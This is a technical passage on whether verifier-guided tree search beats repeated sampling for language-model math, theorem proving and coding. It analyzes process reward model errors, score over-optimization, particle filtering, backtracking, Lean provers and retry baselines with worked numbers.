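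The experiments in the same paper use imperfect verifiers. When the verifier rejects the text so far, the program deletes the last few tokens and the generator rewrites them. On a task that asked CodeLlama-7B for test cases for a Python function, this method produced 71.4% of the requested number of distinct, correct test cases, against 66.0% for the best ordinary sampling setting and 66.3% with a random verifier. A perfect verifier reached only 71.9%, so the generator was now the main limit on performance. Choosing the best of several candidates for each line did worse as the number of candidates grew, falling from 68.4% with two to 55.9% with eight. Some of that drop may come from lost variety, since repeated test cases do not count.

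### Theory for imperfect evaluators

Balcan and colleagues show that a learned verifier can also produce an exponential gain. They assume that the generator has at least a fixed chance of writing a correct next step after any correct beginning, and that the class of verifiers being learned contains a perfect one. The rate of wrong solutions then depends on how often the learned verifier accepts wrong steps, while rejecting correct steps mainly makes the system give up more often. The first assumption rules out dead ends, so it is realistic only if a "correct" step must also make progress.

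*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an evaluator's value estimates are slightly wrong. In one example, the estimates arrive one step late, so every candidate for the next step gets the same score, and a search that only moves forward does no better than the plain generator. A search that can go back can still use the late score, because it shows whether the previous step was a mistake. In the cookie problem, an evaluator might similarly not give "8 cookies" a low score until the next line gives each person half a cookie.

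The VGB algorithm moves around the tree at random. From a partial solution, it may add a step or delete the last one, with probabilities that depend on the generator and the estimated values. If every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value and the score of a finished answer is exact, VGB samples correct solutions with nearly the right probabilities. The number of moves a refined version needs grows roughly with the square of the solution's length, whereas with a perfect evaluator it would grow in proportion to the length.

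Quadratic growth is far better than exponential growth, but only on long or hard problems. Ignoring constant factors, a ten-step problem takes 100 steps with quadratic growth, while sampling whole solutions until one is right takes about 93 steps at *p* = 0.8 and 1,650 at *p* = 0.6. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits in their experiments largely required additional computation. They also need the final score to be exact, which is a strong requirement. Without it, they can guarantee only that typical correct solutions do not become much less likely, and a separate method then has to choose among the samples.

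## Why trained scorers misjudge partial solutions

In the break-even model, the evaluator had a fixed accuracy. A real process reward model (PRM) is much more accurate on some partial solutions than on others, and a search guided by its scores tends to select the ones it overrates. PRMs misjudge partial solutions partly because a step score can mean several things.

### Three meanings of a step score

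A score for a partial solution may estimate any of the following:

- whether the latest step is valid, meaning that it follows from the question and the earlier steps
- whether the partial solution can still succeed, meaning that at least one continuation reaches the right answer
- how likely the generator is to succeed from there, which is the value of the partial solution

These often agree, but not always. The values in this table for Beth's cookies are invented:

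| Partial solution | Latest step valid? | Can it still succeed? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; deal them out one cookie at a time | Yes | Yes | 0.03 |
| 4 × 12 = 48 cookies; there are 16 people | Yes | Only if the generator corrects the count | 0.02 |
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 cookies each | No | Only if the generator corrects the unit | 0.15 |

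The second row's plan of dealing out 96 cookies one at a time is valid, but the generator would usually lose count. The fourth row mistakenly gives each person half a cookie instead of half a dozen, yet the generator is one small correction away from the right answer. A scorer trained on validity would rate the second row higher, while one trained on value would rate the fourth higher.

If corrections count, almost any partial solution in free text can still succeed, because a language model can always write "that was wrong" and start again. Cinquin and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a solution as correct only if its intermediate steps are valid too. In the Game of 24, even a valid step can make success impossible, as when 9 × 10 = 90 leaves numbers that cannot make 24.

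Lightman and colleagues had people label whether steps were valid, while Snell and colleagues trained their PRM to predict value, the chance that the generator reaches a correct answer from a partial solution without search. Ranking by value can therefore mislead a search. Suppose that partial solution A needs five more steps, each with a 50% chance of being right, and partial solution B needs one more step with a 10% chance. Their values are 3% and 10%, so an exact value model ranks B first. But a search that samples four candidates per step and keeps a right one whenever there is one succeeds from A 72% of the time and from B only 34% of the time.

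Rohatgi and colleagues prove that beam search can fail this way even when every value estimate is exact. In the 20-digit version of their example, the generator writes 0s and 1s at random. A string that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and no reward otherwise. A string that starts with 1 always has a reward of 1/512. The average reward after a 0 is 1/1,024, so beam search drops every string that starts with 0, even if it keeps 512 partial strings at a time. It ends with a reward of 1/512, whereas sampling strings in proportion to their reward gives an average of at least 1/3.

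### One PRM on 23 problem sets

Cinquin and colleagues compared sampling with several search methods, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator and the PRM released for it, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Accuracy is averaged over 23 sets of math problems. The last column, calculated from the token counts, gives the number of independent samples that would use as many generated tokens as each method.

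| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens | Equivalent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 million | 8 |
| Majority vote over 8 | 71.4% | 82 million | 8 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 million | 5 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 million | 18 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 210 million | 20 |
| Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) | 71.2% | 894 million | 87 |
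| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million | 64 |
| Coverage of 8 samples | 79.8% | 82 million | 8 |

Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but beam search used 2.6 times as many tokens and MCTS used 11 times as many. Greedy search with six candidates was the only search that used fewer tokens than best-of-8. It scored 1.1 points lower, but that gap might not hold against best-of-5.

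Best-first search did so badly mainly because it finished an answer only 52.7% of the time. It kept returning to short partial solutions, as in the earlier example where a good solution's score fell with depth. A version that favored deeper partial solutions finished 57.1% of the time and scored 48.1%.

The average for MCTS is low because of one set of multiple-choice science questions, on which it scored 31.7%, against 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%. MCTS solved 15 of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Best-of-8 solved nine, and its eight samples included a correct answer for only 13. Search did somewhat better on these hard problems, but 87 samples would probably have included a correct answer for more than 13.

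To find out why search did not help, Cinquin and colleagues measured the correlation between the PRM's scores and whether the final answer was correct. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They conclude that the PRM is less reliable early in a solution, where search has to rely on it.

The decline alone is weak evidence for this, because even a perfect scorer would show one. In the ten-step problem where each step is right with probability 0.8, a scorer that always detects a wrong step has a correlation with the final result of 1 at the end, 0.50 after five steps and 0.17 after one, since the generator can still make a mistake later. Search with that scorer would solve practically every problem.

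The correlation of 0.5 near the end is stronger evidence of misjudgment, because little can go wrong after that point and a perfect scorer's correlation would be close to 1. The gap between best-of-8 and coverage also shows that on about 7% of problems, the generator wrote a correct solution but the PRM ranked a wrong one above it. If the PRM makes such mistakes on finished solutions, it probably makes them on unfinished ones too.

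The PRM was also less reliable on some problems unlike those in its training data, which came from GSM8K and MATH. When it scored whole solutions by their last step, the correlation was 0.56 on GSM8K and 0.71 on MATH, but only 0.31 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. Unfamiliarity does not fully explain the drop, because the correlation was 0.62 on AIME 2024 and 0.70 on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and the PRM had trained on neither. These correlations also seem to pool all the problems in a set, so a scorer can do well on them by giving easy problems higher scores, which does not help it choose between two candidates for the same problem.

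All of these results come from one generator and one PRM. Cinquin and colleagues expect search to disappoint with other PRMs that have the same weaknesses, but their experiment cannot show how common those weaknesses are. Liu and colleagues found that search beat best-of-n when they paired PRMs from the same Qwen2.5-Math family with smaller generators.

### How search falls behind repeated sampling

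Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested two kinds of scorer with beam search in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. Their value model estimates the chance of reaching a right answer, and their process reward model (PRM) estimates whether each step is correct. The generators were fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B.

They measured coverage and compared a search that returns *b* solutions with *b* independent samples:

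| Scorer and benchmark | One solution each | 32 solutions each |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, GSM8K | Search leads by over 20 points | Search trails by about 5 |
| PRM, MATH | Search leads | Search trails by nearly 30 |
| Value model, GSM8K | Search leads | Search trails by about 10 |
| Value model, MATH | Search leads | Search trails by about 20 |

On MATH, sampling overtook the value-guided search at only four solutions, even though the search used more compute. The search sampled eight candidates at each step for every solution it returned, so returning four solutions took about as many tokens as 32 independent samples.

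The same imbalance makes search's early lead hard to interpret. A search that returns one solution uses about as many tokens as eight samples, but Yu and colleagues compared it with a single sample. A fair comparison would be with best-of-8 using the same scorer, which they did not test. Comparing search with coverage, the share of problems that at least one of the eight samples solves, would give sampling an unfair advantage unless a program can check the answers.

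The losses at 32 solutions were largest on hard problems. With DeepSeekMath and the value model, search trailed by 3.1 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 23.9 on the hardest. Snell and colleagues found that beam search did the most harm on easy questions, but they measured the accuracy of a single returned answer rather than coverage. On an easy problem, 32 samples and 32 search results will nearly all include a right solution, so coverage can hardly differ. It can differ a lot on a hard problem, because each sample starts independently while many search results share the same opening. A user benefits from the extra coverage only if there is a way to pick out the right sample.

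Search fell further behind when the problems were unfamiliar. When Yu and colleagues left the hardest level of MATH out of the training data, the deficit of value-guided search on that level grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points. The deficit of search guided by a process reward model (PRM) grew only from 37.8 to 39.1. The PRM did worse than the value model in most of these tests. Yu and colleagues suspect this is partly because its training labels, from the public Math-Shepherd dataset, were noisy and sometimes missing. They did not try larger scorers or more training data.

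They also traced where the value-guided searches failed. For each candidate, the generator wrote several rollouts, and a candidate counted as promising if at least one reached the right answer. A failed search either generated no promising candidate at some step or generated some and pruned them all. Pruning accounted for 77.1% to 88.6% of the failures, depending on the generator and the problems.

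The labels are imprecise, because a candidate with a value of 5% has a 44% chance of failing in all 16 rollouts used for MATH. Some of the candidates the search kept may have been no worse than the ones it dropped. But this imprecision can hardly explain why pruning caused about four in five failures, especially as the search kept eight of 64 candidates at every step.

### Over-optimization of step scores

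Sampling more candidates for a step makes it more likely that one of them is right, but also that a wrong one gets a very high score. A search that always takes the highest score will choose that wrong candidate. This is called over-optimization, where the score goes up while the quality of the solution goes down.

Suppose that 20% of the candidates for a step are right and score 0.8. Wrong candidates normally score 0.3, but one wrong candidate in 100 scores 0.95. The search keeps only the top candidate:

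| Candidates | At least one is right | The search keeps a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 57% |
| 16 | 97% | 86% |
| 64 | Nearly 100% | 60% |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | 13% |

Although this scorer misjudges fewer than one candidate in 100, it becomes nearly useless with 256 candidates. It works best with around 16.

Best-of-n has the same weakness, but it scores each solution only once. Best-of-16 compares 16 scores per problem, while a ten-step search with 16 candidates per step compares 160. If each candidate has a 0.8% chance of being wrong and overrated, as in the example, at least one such candidate appears in 12% of best-of-16 runs and 72% of searches.

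Yu and colleagues saw this in the first step alone. They sampled up to 256 first steps per problem and checked whether the scorer ranked a promising one near the top. With more candidates, a perfect scorer would have found a promising first step for more and more problems. With the real scorers, results improved slightly, leveled off or got worse, even when the search could keep 16 candidates. In complete searches that returned eight solutions, raising the number of candidates also did not improve coverage and sometimes lowered it.

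When Cinquin and colleagues raised the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20, token use more than tripled and accuracy fell from 71.6% to 71.2%. They then tested a search that keeps sampling a step until the expected rise in its best score no longer justifies the compute for another sample. Its two versions scored 70.5% and 71.4%, both significantly below best-of-8. A failure to find higher-scoring steps was evidently not what limited accuracy.

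Developers usually train a scorer on solutions that the generator wrote without search, so the scorer can have a low average error and still be wrong about partial solutions that the generator rarely writes. On hard problems, those are exactly the partial solutions that search is meant to find. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the right answer starts with a long run of 0s that a random generator almost never produces. After that run, the scorer's output doesn't indicate how to continue. Its average error over the generator's strings is tiny, because almost none of them contain the full run, but no algorithm can use the scorer to find the answer efficiently.

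### Choosing steps partly at random

If high scores are unreliable, a search can follow them less strictly. Yu and colleagues replaced the fixed ranking with random selection, in which a candidate with score *v* is chosen with probability proportional to exp(*v*/*T*). A higher temperature *T* makes the choice more random. They measured how often the eight candidates kept out of 64 included at least one promising one. The last two columns show results for levels of MATH that were absent from the training data.

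| Change in selection | GSM8K | MATH | Unseen level 4 | Unseen level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, *T* = 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random, *T* = 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Score after one rollout | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

At *T* = 10, the scores hardly affect which candidate is chosen. If they range from 0 to 1, a candidate scoring 1 is only 10.5% more likely to be chosen than one scoring 0. Choosing almost at random therefore kept a promising candidate more often than following the value model's scores did.

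The measure favors random selection, however, because it requires only one of the eight chosen candidates to be promising. If eight of the 64 candidates are promising, choosing eight at random keeps at least one 68% of the time. A scorer that overrates many similar candidates may fill all eight places with them. But a search that chooses at random at every step amounts to plain sampling that discards seven-eighths of the text it generates.

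Random selection adds no compute, but it would have to improve the search a lot to match simple sampling. With eight solutions and 64 candidates per step, the search uses about as many tokens as 64 samples, and on MATH the value-guided search did worse than sampling even when both methods returned four solutions. Yu and colleagues report only the gains in selection, so it is unclear how much coverage the complete search would have gained.

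Their other remedy is to have the generator finish every candidate once, which is called a rollout, and have the value model score the finished solution. This takes many more tokens. With ten steps and 64 candidates per step, the search generates 640 steps and the rollouts add 2,880, which together equal 352 complete solutions. The remedy raised selection accuracy on MATH by 1.7 points, but averaging the rollout's score with the original score lowered it by 0.8 points. For the same number of tokens, sampling 352 solutions is almost certainly better when a program can check them.

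### Particle filtering

*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) builds a complete method on random selection. The method comes from particle filtering, a statistical technique that uses many weighted guesses to track something that changes over time. The program holds *N* partial solutions, called particles. In each round, the generator adds a step to every particle, and a PRM scores the results. The program then draws *N* new particles from the old ones, with replacement, giving each a probability proportional to exp(score).

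In the cookie example, the three first steps scored 0.92, 0.40 and 0.05. With 16 draws, particle filtering gives them about 8, 5 and 3 particles. REBASE also divides its budget by score, but much more sharply, and gave all 16 to the first step. Particle filtering therefore still explores the lower-scored steps, in case the scorer is wrong.

Particle filtering can still lose a good partial solution by chance. Even if all 16 particles (partial solutions) have the same score, each has a 36% chance of not being drawn in a given round. Independent sampling never loses a correct partial solution this way.

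The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer and a budget of 64 solutions. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Generator | Best-of-64 | Weighted best-of-64 | Diverse verifier tree search | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.6% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 82.6% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.0% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

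Particle filtering also did best on AIME 2024, but it beat weighted best-of-64 by only one to three of the 30 problems. Puri and colleagues report that particle filtering has a scaling rate 4 to 16 times better than that of search, but this compares it with another search method rather than with independent sampling. With Llama-3.2-1B, for example, diverse verifier tree search needed a budget of 32 to match particle filtering with a budget of 8.

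With caching, the generator uses as much compute in particle filtering as it does to write 64 complete solutions. The budget leaves out the scorer's compute, though the scorer reads each solution after every step instead of once at the end. If solutions have ten 50-token steps and the scorer has no cache, particle filtering takes three to five times as much total compute as best-of-64, depending on the size of the generator. An equal-compute comparison would therefore use best-of-200 to best-of-316.

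More samples would probably not close the gaps of 12 and 15 points for the two Llama models. In the Hugging Face experiments, best-of-n with the same 1B model was leveling off at 256 samples. For the two Qwen models, the lead over weighted best-of-64 is 12 or 13 problems out of 500, and more samples might well erase it.

The baselines for the 7B Qwen model also look weak. Using the same generator and PRM, Cinquin and colleagues scored 88.2% on MATH with best-of-8 and 87.0% with a majority vote over eight samples. Puri and colleagues report 87.0% for particle filtering at a budget of 64, and about the same accuracy at a budget of 32. The figures are not strictly comparable, because MATH-500 is only a part of MATH and the two groups may have prompted the model and graded its answers differently. Still, the difference between the two groups' best-of-n results is larger than the gain from particle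 filtering.

Puri and colleagues also chose the PRM and compared ways of combining its scores by testing particle filtering on 100 of the MATH-500 questions, which could favor their method slightly. They did not include majority voting or plain beam search. The results are good evidence that random selection improves on strict ranking for weak generators, but much weaker evidence that it beats sampling for strong ones.

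### Backtracking that tolerates errors

Once random selection has dropped every copy of a partial solution, it cannot bring that solution back. VGB, the random walk by Rohatgi and colleagues, can return to any earlier point because it deletes steps as well as adding them.

The walk goes back one step or forward at random, with probabilities proportional to two weights. The backward weight is the score of the current partial solution. The forward weight is the score of its continuations, averaged according to their probability under the generator. Suppose the scorer gives "48 cookies" 0.40, but the continuations average only 0.10. The walk then goes back with probability 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. If the continuations also average 0.40, it goes back half the time. After an overrated step, the walk is therefore more likely to go back than forward as soon as the continuations score lower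 than the step itself.

The rule also makes the method slow. With exact values, the score of a partial solution equals the average score of its continuations, so half of all moves go backward, and completing ten steps takes about 100 moves.

Each move also needs several candidates. The version that Rohatgi and colleagues tested samples 32 when it can't list every possible continuation. Their steps were single tokens, so each candidate took little compute. If a step is a 50-token line and the program samples new candidates for every move, 100 moves take 160,000 tokens, as many as 320 complete ten-step solutions. Independent sampling finds a right ten-step solution after nine attempts on average if each step is right with probability 0.8, and after 165 if the probability is 0.6. With 20 steps at 0.6, it needs about 27,000 attempts, while the walk uses as many tokens as 640 complete solutions.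 Backtracking could therefore save a lot of compute on long, hard problems, provided the scores are roughly right and a program can check the final answer.

The closest test at equal compute used strings of brackets that must close in the right order. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on such strings and gave it an unusual opening that it seldom completed correctly. The methods they compared with VGB sampled up to 32 blocks of text at a time and chose among them by score. The longest blocks covered almost the whole answer, which made those versions close to best-of-n. With about the same number of calls to the generator, VGB reached a combination of accuracy and variety that none of the other methods matched. However, the scorer was trained on 10,000 completions of that same opening, probably far more than anyone would need to find a correct one by sampling.

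In the other tests, the model wrote either test cases for a Python function or sentences without the letter "e". VGB's sentences were more coherent than those of a method that only moves forward, and its test cases had a more accurate spread of lengths. None of the tests involved mathematical reasoning with a PRM, so the argument for using VGB there is theoretical.

### Scorers that reason before they judge

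Another remedy is to make the scorer more accurate by having it write out its reasoning before it judges a step. Some PRMs have done this since 2025, including one of the models in *ScalePRM*. The scorer can then redo a calculation or reread the question, which might help it detect that "48 cookies" leaves out half of each batch. This does not settle whether the score should measure validity or the generator's chance of success. A scorer that reasons about validity may still give a high score to a valid plan that the generator cannot finish.

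The cost can easily exceed that of the search. Suppose the scorer writes 200 tokens for each judgment. In the ten-step example with 16 candidates per step, the solutions take 8,000 tokens and the 160 judgments take 32,000. The same 40,000 tokens would pay for one of these instead:

| Method | Judgments per solution | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0 | 80 |
| Best-of-n, judging only the finished answer | 1 | 57 |
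| Best-of-n, judging every step | 10 | 16 |

If best-of-n also judges every step, search uses no more compute than sampling. But because each judgment uses compute, a user could save most of them for finished answers, which are usually easier to judge. In the break-even model, when each step is right with probability 0.8, the search must keep a right step 99% of the time to match best-of-57, compared with 97% for best-of-16. The scorer must then make fewer than half as many wrong choices to make up for the compute its own reasoning uses. When each step is right with probability 0.6, the requirement rises from 78% to 87%. These figures leave out the tokens that the scorer reads.

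How much reasoning improves judgments depends on the scorer. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning hardly helped GPT-4 judge answers, though GPT-4 was a prompted model from 2023 with no training as a scorer. In the better runs in *SWE-VERIFIER*, the coding agents called their verifier on only a few steps. Calling a reasoning scorer that sparingly would reduce the compute it uses.

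## Search where answers can be checked exactly

An exact checker makes no scoring mistakes for a search to exploit. Independent sampling benefits just as much, because best-of-n then solves every problem for which at least one sample is correct. Search can therefore beat sampling only by reaching a correct answer with less compute.

Suppose one run of a tree search uses as much compute as 20 samples. If one sample in 100 solves the problem, 20 samples will include a solution 18% of the time, so the search has to succeed more often than that to beat sampling. If one sample in two is right, sampling finds a solution after two samples on average, which takes a tenth of the compute of a single search run.

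Wei and colleagues recommend tree search for tasks with reliable checks on the final answer, such as programs with unit tests. But those checks also improve sampling, so having them isn't enough reason to choose search. On the Game of 24, simple retries with GPT-4o-mini beat tree of thoughts at the same price.

### Checking every tactic or only the end

A Lean proof is a sequence of tactics, which are commands that transform what remains to be proved. After each tactic, Lean either reports an error or returns the new proof state, which lists the known facts and open goals. A search can therefore discard a failed tactic immediately and continue from the last accepted state. Unit tests can rarely check an unfinished program this way because they need code that runs.

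Even Lean checks only whether a tactic is valid, not whether the proof can still succeed. To prove 6 < 8, a prover may pick a third number and try to show that it lies between the two. If it picks 5, Lean accepts the tactic and returns the goals 6 < 5 and 5 < 8. The first goal is false, so the proof can't be completed from there.

Suppose a proof takes ten tactics, and the generator writes a useful one 60% of the time. As in the earlier ten-step problem, sampling whole proofs then takes about 165 attempts on average. Now suppose a program cuts each failed proof at its first error and has the generator continue from there. If Lean rejected every useless tactic, this would take about eight generations on average. But if Lean accepts half of the useless tactics, and each of those leads to a dead end, a program that always continues from the last accepted tactic gets stuck 94% of the time. It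 then has to go back to an earlier tactic, and Lean's output doesn't show which one.

### Whole proofs against proof trees

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested both approaches with the same 7-billion-parameter model. For sampling, the model writes whole proofs and Lean checks each one. For search, the program cuts a failed proof at its first error and adds the accepted tactics to a tree. A form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) then picks a point in the tree, and the model writes the rest of the proof from there.

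Every generation in either method runs to the end of a proof and needs one Lean check, so counting generations is fairer here than in most comparisons. A continuation writes less than a whole proof, because its opening already exists, but it reads more. These are the results on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a set of high-school exercises and competition problems:

| Generations per problem, at most | Whole proofs | Tree search | Lead of search in points |
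|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 54.9% | 55.0% | 0.1 |
| 25,600 | 58.4% | 59.6% | 1.2 |
| 102,400 | 60.2% | 62.7% | 2.5 |
| 204,800, split between two prompts | 61.1% | 63.5% | 2.4 |

At 3,200 generations, search performed about the same as simple sampling. Its lead grew with larger budgets, whereas beam search with a trained scorer often did worse relative to sampling at large budgets. Lean would reject a wrong proof, so a larger budget can't lead this search to return one.

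The lead is small, however. It is three problems at 25,600 generations, where repeated runs varied by about 0.6 points, and six problems at 102,400. The paper gives no error estimate for the two largest budgets. On the 186 test problems of ProofNet, which come from undergraduate textbooks, search was half a point behind at 3,200 generations and three problems ahead at 25,600.

Search seems to reduce compute more than it improves accuracy. With 25,600 generations, it came within 0.6 points of sampling with 102,400. With 102,400 generations, search reached 62.7%. Sampling would need about seven times as many proofs to match that if each further quadrupling added 1.8 points, as the last one did. This estimate rests on very few problems, but it is consistent with the last row of the table, where whole-proof sampling reached only 61.1% with twice the budget and a second prompt to add variety.

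### What the tree needed besides Lean

The search had no value model. A partial proof earns no reward until the search completes it, which may never happen on a hard theorem, so Xin, Ren and colleagues rewarded novelty instead. An iteration gets a reward of 1 if it adds a new proof state to the tree and 0 otherwise. Different tactics that lead to the same state share a node, so a reworded step earns nothing. Ordinary text has no such exact test for whether two steps are equivalent, so MCTS counts paraphrases as new ideas.

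New states get harder to find as the tree grows, so old rewards become misleading. The search therefore discounts them by 1% with each later visit to the same branch. It also gives the model the current proof state before the model generates a continuation, whereas in whole-proof generation the model has to predict the state after each of its own tactics.

Removing any one of these three parts took away most of the gain:

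| Version | 25,600 generations | 102,400 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Search without the novelty reward | 58.2% | 61.1% |
| Search without discounting | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| Search without the proof state in the prompt | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Full search | 59.6% | 62.7% |

The three reduced versions still continue from accepted tactics, but at the larger budget they solve only one or two more problems than sampling. Reusing verified openings therefore helped little here unless the model was given the proof state and the search was designed to favor new paths.

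### Why passes and tactics are hard to equate

Other provers generate one tactic at a time. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, use best-first search with no value model. They rank each proof state by the probabilities that the generator gave to the tactics leading to it:

score = (sum of the log probabilities) / L^α

*L* is the number of tactics so far, and α controls how much the score favors long proofs. With α = 0, a path of ten tactics with probability 0.5 each scores −6.9 and ranks below a single tactic with probability 0.01, which scores −4.6. Greedy best-first search stalls because it tends to abandon deep solutions in this way. With α = 0.5, the long path scores −2.2 and ranks first.

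The system solved 70.83% of miniF2F with α = 0.5, and 72.95% when Xin, Xi and colleagues combined the proofs found with three values of α. They compare it with other provers by multiplying the number of passes, the tactics generated per expansion and the expansions per pass:

| Prover | Budget | Model calls, at most | One call writes | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with search | 32 × 6,400 | 204,800 | The rest of a proof | 63.5% |
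| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 256 × 32 × 600 | 4.9 million | One tactic | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver | 600 × 8 × 400 | 1.9 million | One tactic | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover | 2,048 × 2 × 600 | 2.5 million | One tactic | 70.83% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's budget is restated as 32 × 16 × 400 tactics for ease of comparison. The product is still 204,800, so the conversion counts a continuation of up to 2,048 tokens as one tactic. Most tactics are far shorter, and common ones take no more than about 50 tokens. If a continuation averages 500 tokens and a tactic 20, BFS-Prover makes 12 times as many calls as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 but writes about half as many tokens.

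The term "pass" is just as ambiguous. A pass is one proof in whole-proof sampling, but a search of up to 1,200 tactics in BFS-Prover. Proofs in two samples from BFS-Prover's training averaged 10 and 17 tactics, so one of its passes may generate as many tactics as 70 to 120 whole proofs.

Both units also omit other computation. InternLM2.5-StepProver and HunyuanProver also use a value model, which Xin, Xi and colleagues say effectively doubles the number of calls. Lean takes computing time too, and the DeepSeek experiments ran it on a cluster with thousands of processor cores. All the budgets are upper limits, because a prover stops when it finds a proof. A fair comparison would report each method's input and output tokens and the time Lean took.

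BFS-Prover's seven-point lead over DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 is poor evidence that search beats sampling, because the systems use different base models and training data, and the BFS-Prover paper has no whole-proof baseline for its own model. The lead is better evidence that a prover can do without MCTS or a value model. Increasing BFS-Prover's passes from 64 to 2,048 raised its accuracy from 64.98% to 70.83%, about 1.2 points per doubling. Whole-proof sampling with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 gained about the same per doubling between 3,200 and 25,600 proofs, and slightly less after that.

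Both provers have 7 billion parameters, and the newer one dates from early 2025. The results may not hold for later provers, especially any that reason at length before writing a proof.

### Retries against a tree on HumanEval

On short programming tasks, retrying was both cheaper and more accurate than a published tree search. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, ran Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which combines MCTS with scores and written reflections from a language model. They compared it with much simpler methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each ask for one Python function. The figures are averages over five runs:

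| Method | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one answer | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-4, up to five tries | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4, up to five tries with rising temperature | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| GPT-4 with LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| GPT-3.5, one answer | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 with LATS | 80.4% | $9.49 |

The retry methods run each program on the example tests that come with the problem and try again only if it fails. Most first answers pass, so allowing five tries adds about 30% to the cost of one answer. LATS cost more than 50 times as much as retrying and did no better than a single GPT-4 answer. It improved GPT-3.5 by 6.5 points, but a single GPT-4 answer was more accurate and cost about a fifth as much.

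Results were similar with an older version of GPT-4, where LATS scored 83.5% for $360 and retries scored 88.8% for $3.95. Some problems took LATS more than two hours.

Search can improve results only slightly on HumanEval because GPT-4 solves nine in ten problems on the first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues say that planning and reflection may still help on harder programming tasks. LATS and the baseline also used different tests. LATS has the model write some of its tests, up to four per problem with GPT-4, and a wrong test can steer the search away from a correct program. The experiment therefore shows that LATS was poor value on HumanEval, but it is weaker evidence about tree search that uses the same tests as the baseline.

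### When wrong programs pass the tests

Incomplete tests also hurt another of the simple methods, which starts with a small Llama model and moves to a more expensive one whenever a program fails the example tests, ending with GPT-4. With exact tests, it should do at least as well as GPT-4 alone. It scored 85.0%, 4.6 points below GPT-4 alone, because some wrong programs from the cheaper models passed the example tests but failed the ones used for grading.

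More sampling cannot remove such errors. Suppose 5% of a generator's programs are right and another 2% are wrong but pass the example tests. If the program returns the first answer that passes, the results are:

| Samples, at most | At least one is right | The returned program is right |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56% | 49% |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 71% |

The ceiling is 5 / (5 + 2), or 71%. On a harder problem, where only 0.5% of programs are right and 2% are wrong but still pass, the ceiling is 0.5 / (0.5 + 2), or 20%.

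Tree search has the same kind of ceiling, which it can raise only by making correct programs more common relative to wrong ones that pass the visible example tests. It could also lower the ceiling, since a search that revises a program until it passes those tests may fit the tests instead of solving the problem. Grading on other tests is therefore more important for methods that rely more on the example tests.

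### Searching over revisions

Code search can avoid scoring partial programs by making each node in the tree a complete program. Each branch is a revision that the model writes after reading earlier programs and their test results. A failed program still provides information, such as an error message or the share of tests it passed.

*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) presents an adaptive search of this kind from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Ordinary MCTS fixes the number of branches at each point in advance, whereas the adaptive version chooses each time whether to write a new program or revise an existing one.

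In one variant, the search algorithm chooses between writing a new program and revising an existing one, and keeps a probability distribution for the score of each option. Suppose three new programs pass 80%, 0% and 20% of the tests, and two revisions pass 80% and 90%. Each option starts with 0.5 imaginary passes and 0.5 imaginary failures. New programs then have 1.5 passes and 2.5 failures, for an average of 0.38, while revisions have 2.2 and 0.8, for an average of 0.73. The algorithm draws a random number from each distribution and takes the option with the higher number. It will usually revise, but sometimes it writes a new program, in case further revision doesn't help.

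The main experiment used competitive programming problems, with public tests to guide the search and hidden tests to grade the result. Every method had the same number of model calls, up to 128 for GPT-4o and 512 for the open model DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-4o, all the adaptive search variants beat repeated sampling and standard MCTS at most budgets. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods performed about equally at small budgets, and adaptive search did better only at larger ones, mostly beyond 64 calls.

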